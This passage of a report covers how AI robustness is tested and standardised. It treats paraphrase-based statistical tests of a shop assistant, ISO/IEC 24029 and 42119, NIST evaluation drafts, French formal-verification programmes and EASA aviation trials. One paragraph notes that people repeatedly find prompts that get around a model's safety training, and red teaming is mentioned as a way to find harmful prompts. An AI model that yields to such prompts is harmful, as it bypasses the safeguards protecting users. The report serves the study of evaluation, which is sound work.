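For a model that writes free text, an assessor can define a probability distribution over prompts, sample from it and calculate a confidence interval for the share of acceptable answers. Chaudhary and colleagues used this approach in a 2025 paper on bias. They used sets of prompts that differed only in the group of people mentioned, with random text added in front. The resulting certificate bounds the probability that the model's answers to such a set are unbiased.

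For the shop's assistant, the distribution could combine a random customer question with a random greeting and a random typo. If 48 of 50 answers are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of acceptable answers is 86.3% to 99.5%. This fits the draft's rule for statistical reliability engineering because it puts an upper limit of 13.7% on the probability of a violation.

This "certificate" is an ordinary statistical estimate for one distribution of prompts, and it depends on the person or program that judges the answers.

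### A paraphrase test with 3,000 results

Suppose the shop allows its assistant to give the wrong answer to at most 10% of questions, however customers phrase them. The assessor picks 300 real questions at random, has 10 paraphrases written for each, and runs each paraphrase once with the settings the shop uses. The written return policy determines whether the right answer is yes or no.

People then check the paraphrases. If 2% of them accidentally changed the right answer, a perfect assistant would appear to fail 60 of the 3,000 tests. That would matter little with a limit of 10%, but with a limit of 1% the assistant would fail the assessment.

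The assistant gives 255 wrong answers, or 8.5%. If the 3,000 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 7.5% to 9.5%, entirely below the limit. But results for paraphrases of the same question tend to match, like those for several foggy versions of one photograph. If the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.5, an assistant that fails on one wording of a question has about a 54% chance of failing on another.

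With n prompts and m paraphrases of each, the number of independent results that would carry the same information is

n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ) = 300 · 10 / (1 + 9 · 0.5) = 3,000 / 5.5 ≈ 545.

The denominator is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the average. With 545 results, the interval widens to between 6.2% and 10.8%, so the true rate could be above the limit. The assistant still passes under the draft's rule, which uses only the measured 8.5%.

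More paraphrases would hardly help, because 300 prompts with any number of paraphrases would be equivalent to at most 300/0.5 = 600 independent results. Using 1,500 prompts with two paraphrases each would keep the total at 3,000 runs but make them equivalent to 2,000 independent results.

The assessor can estimate the correlation from the results. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, describes a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation within a question. NIST applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, but their results for each question were more consistent on word problems about tables than on logical fallacies. Tasks with the same average score can therefore require different sample sizes.

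NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In the example, the interval for the 300 questions alone is about 7.8% to 9.2%, since it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. So the shop can claim that the assistant meets the limit on these 300 questions, but not yet on its customers' questions in general.

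### Does the methodology carry over?

The shop's test followed the same steps as a test of a camera in fog, and none of those steps depends on whether the network processes pixels or words. In the draft of Part 3, ISO also notes that some statistical methods don't need a detailed specification of the expected response, because the data can capture it implicitly. A collection of questions with good and bad sample answers can therefore partly replace the missing formula.

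Critics can reply that such a test measures the wrong thing. If the assistant invents a 60-day return period and repeats it in response to all 10 paraphrases, its answer is perfectly stable. Language models can also disclose private data or give biased advice in response to an ordinary prompt. People have repeatedly found prompts that get around a model's safety training, and these need not be small variations of a normal request.

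A failure rate also counts all failures equally. The Princeton researchers point out that an agent may return a result in the wrong format, which is harmless, or delete a company's database. An assessor can set a separate, stricter threshold for serious failures, but then needs far more data. If none of the 3,000 runs in the shop's test produced a serious failure, the cautious approach would be to count each of the 300 questions once, which would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures at about 1% instead of 0.1%.

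The objection is right about stability, but it does not justify rejecting the whole method. An invented return period is a performance failure, which the series treats separately from robustness, and measuring accuracy against the written policy would reveal it. The methodology works for an application with a defined purpose and checkable answers. The claim that a general-purpose model as a whole is "robust" has no clear meaning under these standards. A paraphrase test also cannot replace a deliberate search for prompts designed to cause harm.

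### Standards for testing generative models

SC 42 is working on such tests in ISO/IEC 42119, another series, which covers testing AI. Part 2, which ISO (2025) published in November 2025, applies existing software testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on risk. Part 3, on verification and validation, will include formal methods and simulation, and was still a draft in January 2026, according to SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026).

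Part 7 covers red teaming, in which people or programs look for prompts and other inputs that make a system fail. Its ISO scope includes identifying risks and planning and running the tests. The project began in April 2025. In late August 2026, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* still listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage.

Part 8 comes closest to filling the gap in the 24029 series, because it covers systems that answer text prompts with text. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced the country's proposal in April and called it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. In the proposal, ISO says these systems need different assessment methods because their output is "less bounded and predictable". The standard will combine red teaming with benchmarking, which compares results with criteria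 set in advance. It will not set a minimum number of prompts, so two laboratories could follow it and still base their conclusions on very different amounts of evidence. In June 2026, ISO listed the project as newly registered (stage 20.00).

The draft of Part 3 of the robustness series refers to ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language processing, for metrics. According to its ISO scope, ISO/IEC 23282 covers measuring the quality of a system's results to assess its functional suitability, which is performance rather than robustness. The contents list from DIN (2026) includes question answering, summarization, text generation and code generation, as well as protocols for human judges. It also includes several alternative metrics for generated text, such as ROUGE, but no clause has robustness in its title. ISO (2026) opened the draft for comment from 6 September to 4 November. A separate project,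 ISO/IEC 25590, will give guidance on the quality of generative AI output; ISO lists it as a committee draft.

NIST has moved faster, but its documents are voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 as a draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. The Princeton researchers note that the draft's glossary defines robustness as maintaining performance under "a variety of circumstances", a more realistic goal than "any circumstances". They recommend that NIST treat repeated runs and changes to the prompt as basic requirements.

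Another NIST draft, AI 200-2, describes how an organisation can design an evaluation around its own objectives. The comment period ended on 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST pilot that measures the "technical and contextual robustness" of language models by combining expert judgements with feedback from human testers. Another NIST programme uses test data that developers have not seen and will start with models that process both pictures and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Unseen data matter for robustness because a model trained on the test questions may handle every paraphrase of them well and still fail on new questions.

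None of these documents yet gives an assessor a complete procedure for the shop's assistant. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves out red teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. For now, the assessor can take the planning and threshold rules from the draft of Part 3, the statistical methods from NIST AI 800-3, and the methods for finding harmful prompts from current red-teaming practice.

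## Which French and European programmes stand behind the standards?

The forewords to the 24029 series list no authors because ISO and IEC credit their documents to committees, but other committee papers identify the people involved. The head of one French company has edited every part, within a working group led from Ireland. French research programmes developed related methods over the same years, and European aviation projects tried some of them on realistic systems.

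### Who wrote the three parts

Arnault Ioualalen, the chief executive of Numalis, edits all three parts, according to both the company and *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024). An editor drafts the text and incorporates other experts' contributions and comments. The subcommittee, SC 42, appoints editors by resolution. At its October 2024 meeting in Versailles, for example, it appointed a Korean editor for a report on data profiles and recorded an objection from France.

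David Filip leads WG 3, the working group on trustworthiness that prepares the series. He and the group's secretary come from Ireland's standards body, according to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025).

StandICT.eu funds experts who take part in standardisation. Its page for ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 lists Patrick Bezombes of France as "convenor", but his profile gives this as his general role, so the label does not show that he leads the work on Part 3. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page about a European standard on accuracy, lists three people as "convenor". Bezombes's funded projects concerned a roadmap for AI standards and the description of operating domains.

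It is less clear who proposed the series. Numalis' *Publication of the ISO 24029-1* (2021) calls Part 1 the first AI standard "pushed by France". A French proposal is plausible, but the company has an interest in claiming one, and another of its pages wrongly dates Parts 1 and 2 to 2019 and 2021 instead of 2021 and 2023. The public text of ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 2 names no country. For Part 3, ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports only that SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on the new project.

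AFNOR, the French standards body, sends experts to SC 42 and votes there. Bezombes chaired AFNOR's AI committee and headed the French delegation, but the contributions he lists (Bezombes, 2019) concern terminology and governance, not robustness. AFNOR's *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026) presents standards as a pillar of industrial policy and a means of sovereignty and influence. The strategy appeared after Parts 1 and 2, so it is weak evidence of why France supported them.

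In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered a preliminary Part 5 on applying the methodology to AI algorithms other than neural networks, but five months later Filip's group decided that the proposal needed more work.

### A French tradition of program analysis

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a way to prove facts about a program without running it. Its best-known success came in 2003, when Astrée, an analyser they built in Paris with colleagues, proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors such as division by zero. The program had 132,000 lines of code, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer.

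In Part 1, abstract interpretation has a subclause and a one-page annex, and it is the only proof technique with an annex. This choice may trace back to the Cousots, and the background of the editor, Arnault Ioualalen, supports the idea. He has a doctorate in computer science and co-founded Numalis in 2015 to sell software that uses formal methods, according to SIDO's *Arnault Ioualalen*, a biography from a technology fair. In 2012 he and Matthieu Martel published a new abstract domain, the kind of "shape" that abstract interpretation uses to describe a set of values.

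That paper was about formulas that are equal in exact arithmetic but round differently on a computer. The editor's expertise may explain why the draft of Part 3 covers reordered calculations even though it concerns statistics, but no public record confirms this.

The link between the Cousots and the annex is also an inference. An editor from another country could reasonably have included the same annex, because researchers in several countries were already applying abstract interpretation to neural networks before Part 1 appeared. Pulina and Tacchella in Genoa did so in 2010, and Gehr and colleagues at ETH Zurich published the influential AI² analyser in 2018.

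### What the French programmes built

Confiance.ai was the main industrial programme. It was part of a French "grand challenge" on making AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable, and ran from 2021 to 2024 with a budget of about €45 million. Its partners, including Airbus, Renault, Thales and the public research institutes CEA and Inria, developed engineering methods and tools that a successor association now maintains.

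One of these tools is AIMOS, which automates metamorphic testing across a whole dataset. CEA-List, the CEA institute that developed it, says the tool draws on formal methods to make reliability testing easier. It is still a testing tool, so its results belong with the targeted tests in the draft of Part 3 rather than with proofs.

ANITI, in Toulouse, is one of four AI institutes that the French state selected in 2019, and it won renewed funding in 2024. The related DEEL project brings together researchers and aerospace companies from Toulouse and Quebec. Its 2021 white paper on machine learning in certified systems lists robustness, verifiability and the difficulty of specifying a task among the main obstacles to certification.

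DEEL also built a library, deel-lip, for training networks that are easy to certify. It constrains every layer so that the output cannot change by more than the input does, which means L = 1 in the earlier formula for Lipschitz robustness. The assessor can then read the stable radius directly from the output, without a solver or a search.

In the two-input network from the earlier examples, the output y changes at most twice as fast as the input, measured by Euclidean distance, so z = y/2 satisfies the constraint and gives the same labels. At the sample (1, 0.6), z is 0.6. No input change smaller than 0.6 can therefore bring z to zero, and the nearest failure, at (1, 0), is exactly 0.6 away. In a large network, the guaranteed radius is usually smaller than the true one. The method also doesn't help an assessor who receives a finished network, because the developer has to apply the constraint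 during training, often losing some accuracy.

CEA-List works on finished networks. Its verifier PyRAT uses abstract interpretation and came third in VNN-COMP in 2023 and second in 2024, according to CEA-List's *PyRAT wins formal verification competition*. The institute's CAISAR platform passes the same property to several such verifiers.

The SAIF project continues this work with state funding under the France 2030 investment plan. *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods* (Chihani, 2023) lists CEA's tasks, which include an open framework that unifies verification tools, as well as monitoring and fail-safe procedures. According to Inria's project page, SAIF aims to extend formal methods to recurrent and graph networks and to data such as time series. Part 2 is weak on recurrent networks, so progress here could improve a future edition. Caterina Urban, who coordinates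 SAIF, wrote her doctorate under Radhia Cousot and Antoine Miné. The Cousots therefore have a documented influence on French research into neural networks, though not on Part 1.

LNE, the French testing institute, contributed experience with experiments. In a 2019 defence project under Thales, it designed test protocols while Numalis measured robustness with formal tools. According to Numalis, the aim was to create a validation strategy for networks that interpret images from optical sensors. Numalis' *Projects Consortium* describes another project, for the European Space Agency in 2019 and 2020, on verifying networks that help steer spacecraft. The company gained experience from both projects, but the descriptions give no measured results to show how well its methods worked.

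Germany published DIN SPEC 92001-2 in December 2020, slightly earlier than Part 1. It sets quality requirements for robustness across an AI system's life cycle. It separates adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, which is resistance to disturbances such as noise and blur. That division is easier to apply to a sticker or a dirty lens than the division by domain in the draft of Part 3. But a DIN SPEC doesn't need the broad consensus of a full standard, so its requirements carry less weight.

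### Trials in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace carried out the fullest public trial of formal methods for a European regulator. They published it in April 2023 as ForMuLA ("formal methods use for learning assurance"). Learning assurance is EASA's term for evidence that a developer has controlled the errors that data and training can introduce into a system.

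The network in the trial estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing, so that an airline can replace it when necessary instead of at fixed intervals. The network takes a series of recent measurements, including vibration indicators, and returns a single number. The analysts checked two main kinds of property.

Stability limits how far the estimate may move when the measurements change slightly. In Part 2's terms, this would be sensitivity, because the output is a number rather than a label. An aviation engineer and an assessor who follows Part 2 should therefore agree on the formula before they compare results.

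Monotonicity concerns the direction of the change. If an indicator of damage rises and everything else stays the same, the estimated life must not rise:

x′ⱼ ≥ xⱼ, with all other inputs equal, implies f(x′) ≤ f(x).

Suppose a stability check allows an estimate to change by at most 15 hours when vibration changes by up to 5%. A network that raises its estimate from 100 to 110 hours when vibration increases by 5% passes, even though more vibration is a sign of wear and should lower the estimate. Monotonicity is not one of Part 2's four properties, but it was one of the most useful in this case because an engineer can justify it from the physics of the bearing.

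The trial showed that tools could check such requirements on a realistic network and return proofs or counterexamples. Checking became harder as more measurements were allowed to vary at once. EASA and Collins did not present proof as a replacement for testing. Collins also gave three networks of this type to VNN-COMP in 2022, and the leading tools have solved nearly all the instances.

These results are encouraging for small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning, but they provide little evidence about networks that interpret camera images. The system also supports maintenance planning, which is less critical than controlling an aircraft in flight.

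EASA's MLEAP project covered a wider range of systems between 2022 and 2024. Airbus Protect led it, with LNE and Numalis as partners. According to Numalis, the project's purpose was to examine how EASA's guideline for certifying AI models could be applied. The partners studied data quality, generalisation and robustness. Their cases were transcription of air traffic control speech, visual inspection of aircraft for damage, and the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks.

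Only ACAS Xu, which has five physical inputs, is a natural candidate for complete proofs. The speech and photograph cases depend much more on test data, so the choice of cases supports the division between Parts 2 and 3. The editor's company was one of the three partners, so the cases are not an independent test of the series.

In 2025, EUROCAE and SAE, which write aviation standards, were still jointly preparing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for aircraft products that contain machine learning. It concerns the whole development process, in which proofs and robustness tests could serve as evidence. Developers would need to check its current status.

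### Can a tool vendor edit the standard fairly?

Numalis sells Saimple, a tool that analyses the robustness of neural networks, and advertises it as a way to comply with robustness standards. Its chief executive edits the international series and contributes to the European requirements. In a presentation, Numalis tells potential customers that "'probably' safe is unacceptable" in critical applications. If a standard required proof where a statistical test would be enough, the company's market would grow. The annex on abstract interpretation describes the technique that Saimple uses.

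The same concern applies to other participants. Ilyes Azouani directs a testing laboratory and, in his StandICT.eu profile (*Ilyes AZOUANI*), expects the European robustness standard to support a market for independent AI testing. People who understand these methods well enough to standardise them often earn their living from them, so a committee that excluded such people would have little practical knowledge.

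The main reply is that an editor doesn't decide alone. National bodies had twelve weeks in 2022 to comment and vote on the draft of Part 2, and Greece's standards body submitted the December 2025 draft of Part 3 to its own experts. SC 42 has 49 voting members and more than 800 experts. The texts also include points that a vendor of proof tools would be unlikely to emphasise. Part 2 states that formal methods can be hard to scale, and the same editor is responsible for a part on statistical methods.

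But the number of members is a poor guide to how many people work on a particular document. Between April and October 2024, Filip's working group held 41 online meetings, of which only two concerned Part 3. He reported that two more had been cancelled for lack of contributions, and called for experts to engage more. *Lauriane Aufrant*, another StandICT.eu profile, reports her warning that the European AI committee also has too few experts for the standards the Commission has requested. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* is a public appeal for more experts.

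A vote by many countries protects well against a text that openly favours one company. It protects less well against omissions, because a national expert can easily object to a bad sentence but may not notice a missing clause. For example, Parts 2 and 3 have no heading for qualified tools or checkable proofs, and requiring either would create work for every vendor. There is no evidence that anyone left these requirements out for that reason, but buyers and independent testers have the most to gain from proposing them.

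### Adoption in Europe and elsewhere

The European standards bodies approved Part 1 without changes on 17 December 2023. The European edition is still a technical report, so *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) lists it as optional for the AI Act.

ISO/IEC prepared Part 2 with CEN/CLC JTC 21, the European committee on AI, under an agreement that lets international and European bodies develop standards jointly. The July 2022 British draft of ISO/IEC's text carried the letters "EN", which mark a European standard. But after that draft passed its ballot, BSI invited comments on a separate proposal to adopt Part 2, in *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*.

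Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series does not seem to have become a European standard, although the European committee helped write it. In December 2024, a public register still showed the European version at the preliminary stage it had reached in January 2023. The British, Danish and Norwegian editions of Part 2 also have no "EN" in their numbers. All three countries belong to CEN, whose members must adopt every European standard and normally include "EN" in the number.

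India and Australia have adopted Part 2 as well, and Russia has its own edition of Part 1. A national edition makes a document easier to buy and cite, but it doesn't show that anyone uses it. Training courses are slightly better evidence of interest, and BSI's *Robustesse des réseaux neuronaux* (2025) advertises one on Part 1 for French speakers.

GuardAI is an EU-funded project on AI in drones, vehicles and mobile networks. Mavroyiannos and colleagues collected 886 published and draft standards for the project and selected only Parts 1 and 2 for detailed study. They presented both at a seminar for the project's partners. They describe Part 2 as a source of testing techniques, although it is about proof. Their review reports no assessment of a network under either part.

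The series could have more influence through a new European standard, EN 18229-5, on the robustness of AI systems. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the project's start date as 4 August 2026. An older entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still combines accuracy and robustness in Part 2 of the framework, so the committee appears to have split the subject. If the Commission accepts the new standard as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act.

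Azouani says that the new standard will base its methods on the 24029 series and leave cybersecurity to a separate document. It is also meant to help providers and laboratories derive thresholds for stability and sensitivity from the acceptable level of risk. If the final text keeps this link to risk, a supplier with a weak network would find it harder to justify a lenient threshold.
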